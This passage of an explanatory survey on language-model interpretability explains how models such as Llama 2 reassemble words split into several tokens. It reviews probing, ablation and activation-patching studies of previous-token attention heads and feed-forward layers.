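The explanation did help them find sentences that confuse the model. If an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes before John gives something away, both names are repeated. The model then favoured "John" in 23 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence was about John. We would expect this mistake from either route, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and also attributes the detection of the repeated name to duplicate-token and induction heads together.

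### Putting a word back together

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", and because of the causal mask, only the last one can attend to the whole word. Researchers call the process of combining the pieces detokenization.

Models sometimes fail to combine a word's tokens. Llama 2 has a single token for "advanced", but an experimenter can split the word into two tokens. With "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts almost the same next tokens as it does for the whole word. With "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

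A feed-forward neuron could recognise a two-part expression if an attention head had already copied the first part to the second. Suppose the neuron reads one signal that is 1 when the previous token is "social" and another that is 1 when the current token is "security", and computes

max(0, previous + current − 1.5)

The result is 0.5 for "social security" and 0 for "social media" or "national security". The negative offset means neither word alone is enough to make the result positive.

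In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for such neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each of 21 compound expressions with phrases that shared only its first or only its second word. They then trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons, to find which neurons distinguished the phrases.

In the early layers, they found few neurons devoted to a single expression. A typical neuron responded to many unrelated expressions, and the model identified "social security" by combining several such neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, lets the model recognise more expressions than it has neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons could recognise 1,000 expressions if each neuron responded to one, but it contains about 166 million different groups of three neurons. Groups that overlap too much would interfere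 with one another, so the real capacity is far smaller than 166 million, but it can still exceed the number of neurons.

The controls show that some attention head must have carried information about the first word to the second. Gurnee and colleagues did not identify the head, so a previous-token head is only a plausible candidate.

### The pieces fade from the residual stream

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) asked how long the individual pieces remain readable. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict, from the vector at one position, the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens. They tested the Llama-2 probes on 5,063 factual prompts about subjects such as "Star Wars". In the early layers, accuracy on both the current and previous tokens dropped sharply at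 the last token of a subject, but not at other tokens. The same drop appeared at the last tokens of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles.

They used this pattern to score how much the model treats a sequence of n tokens as a unit. They add up how much the probes' probabilities for tokens inside the sequence drop from layer 1 to layer 9, subtract the drops for tokens outside it, and divide by 2n + 1. Suppose that at the end of "Hawai" + "i", the probability of "i" drops by 0.8 and that of "Hawai" by 0.9, while the drops for outside tokens total 0.3. The score is then (0.8 + 0.9 − 0.3)/5 = 0.28.

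This method was an unreliable way to list the words a model knows. About 45 percent of the sequences it found for Llama-2 in the Wikipedia articles were multi-token words or names, but it found less than 2 percent of all such words. For Llama-3, only 5 percent of the sequences were words or names, partly because its vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words are split into multiple tokens.

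Information about the previous token can only fade from a position if some head has copied it there, so the result fits early previous-token heads well. It doesn't show that these heads are necessary, since Feucht and colleagues did not remove any heads. A failed linear probe also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since it could remain in a form the probe can't detect.

### An inner lexicon

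Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, propose that the model looks up whole words in an inner lexicon. They first tested whether Llama2-7B distinguishes real words from invented ones. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier distinguished the two groups with 89 percent accuracy using the last token's vector in layer 13. Accuracy was only 61 percent using the second-to-last token, which suggests that the difference depends on having the whole word.

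They also tested whether the model can use the last piece's vector in place of the whole word by inserting it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original multi-token word in up to 64 percent of cases, and 77 percent of the words worked with a vector from at least one layer. The model had never received such vectors as input during training.

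Their ablation shows that feed-forward layers are important. They split single-token words such as "eating" into a root and a suffix, and found the few feed-forward outputs at the suffix that most resembled the whole word. When they removed these outputs, which came from about 5 percent of the layers for each word, the suffix's vector matched the original word 18 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. Removing the same number of random outputs made little difference. They also split country names and asked the model for the capital. Removing the selected outputs lowered accuracy from 88 percent to 41 percent, while random removals lowered it to 74 percent.

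Kaplan and colleagues had weaker evidence about attention. They measured how much the second token of 5,571 two-token words attended to the first. In the first two or three layers, it attended to the first token more than an ordinary single-token word attends to the token before it, and in later layers it attended less. These measurements are averages over heads, and the researchers did not block the attention to see whether word assembly failed. They showed that feed-forward layers are needed, but their only evidence for attention's role is its timing.

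### Which heads carry the first piece?

Other kinds of head besides previous-token heads could also help combine the tokens of a word or name. Kamoda and colleagues searched the weights of GPT-2's first layer for heads that favour tokens likely to pair with the current one. For the token "iens", L0H7 gives its highest content scores to " sap" and "Al", which would make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", it favours "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They then tested whether each head gives higher scores to pairs that occur in real text, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. L0H7 reached 0.88, and the duplicate-token head L0H1 reached 0.40.

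L0H7 also favours nearby positions, so it could find the first half of a word by combining distance with content. In "Peter Jackson", it would behave much like a previous-token head, but it would do so less when the preceding token is unlikely to pair with the current one. This analysis uses only weights, so it shows what the head tends to attend to but not whether assembling words depends on it.

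Busigin and Pinter (2026) give stronger evidence in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They split single-token words in two and compared, near the end of Llama 2 7B, the vector at the second piece with the vector for the intact word. The cosine similarity measures how well the model has rebuilt the word. It was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or". Both examples have the same second piece, so the difference must come from the first.

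The researchers ran the model on the failed split but replaced the attention output at the second piece with that from the successful split. In layer 1, counted from zero, this made the result resemble the successful split's word, "poor". Over thousands of pairs, the average similarity to the successful split's word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful split itself. The patch closed 53 percent of the gap, more than patching attention or feed-forward output in any other layer. Patching in attention output from an unrelated word closed 8 percent.

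Three heads account for most of this effect. Patching L1H27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, patching L1H24 and L1H28 together closed 7 percent, and patching all three closed 39 percent. The effect came almost entirely from the values at the first piece, while patching the queries, keys or attention weights changed almost nothing. The heads evidently attend in a similar way whatever the first piece is, as expected of previous-token heads.

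But Busigin and Pinter don't report previous-token scores for these heads. Their inputs contained only BOS and two pieces, so the only earlier token a head could attend to, besides BOS, was the previous one. A head that spreads its attention over the last ten tokens would look the same in this test. They showed that particular heads carry the first piece, but one would have to examine those heads on longer texts to know whether they are previous-token heads.

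In ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closed 6 percent of the gap, compared with 51 percent for split words. The heads might pass on less information about ordinary words, or they might pass on just as much but with less effect, because the meaning of "cat" hardly depends on the word before it.

### What the feed-forward layer adds

Busigin and Pinter also compared splits that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder", which succeeds, and "fo" + "od", which fails. Patching the layer 1 attention output now closed only 1 percent of the gap, because attention carried nearly the same information in both cases. Patching the feed-forward output closed 53 percent. The heads supply the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the second.

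They then multiplied the feed-forward output by factors from 0 to 4. Similarity to the intact word rose smoothly up to the normal strength, then fell. They argue that this rules out the kind of discrete lookup Kaplan and colleagues propose. That claim seems too strong, because adding more or less of a stored vector would also change the similarity smoothly. Varying the strength of the network's input would better test whether it retrieves a fixed entry.

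Words with more pieces take more layers to process. In Llama 2 7B, the vector at the last piece closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces help pass information along, each about a layer later than the piece before it, as a chain of previous-token heads would. However, replacing the middle pieces' vectors in five-piece words with those from a failed split lowered the final similarity by at most 21 percent, so information probably also moves directly from earlier pieces to the last one.

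The number of layers varied with position encoding in the 12 models that Busigin and Pinter tested. The table gives results for six of these models on two-piece words. The third column shows how much of the gap closed when Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream after layer 1.

| Model | Encoding | Closed after layer 1 | First layer to close 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 82.8% | 1 |
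| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 60.5% | 2 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned vectors | 4.0% | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned vectors | 2.3% | 7 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned vectors | 15.7% | 10 |

All six rotary models needed at most three layers after the first, and all five models with learned position vectors needed at least five. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are a useful comparison because they share a tokenizer and training data, though GPT-J is more than four times as large. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with relative position encoding can attend sharply to the preceding piece immediately, whereas a model with learned position vectors first has to compute which piece that is. They have not tested this explanation. Training otherwise identical models with each encoding would separate the effect of the encoding from other differences between these families.
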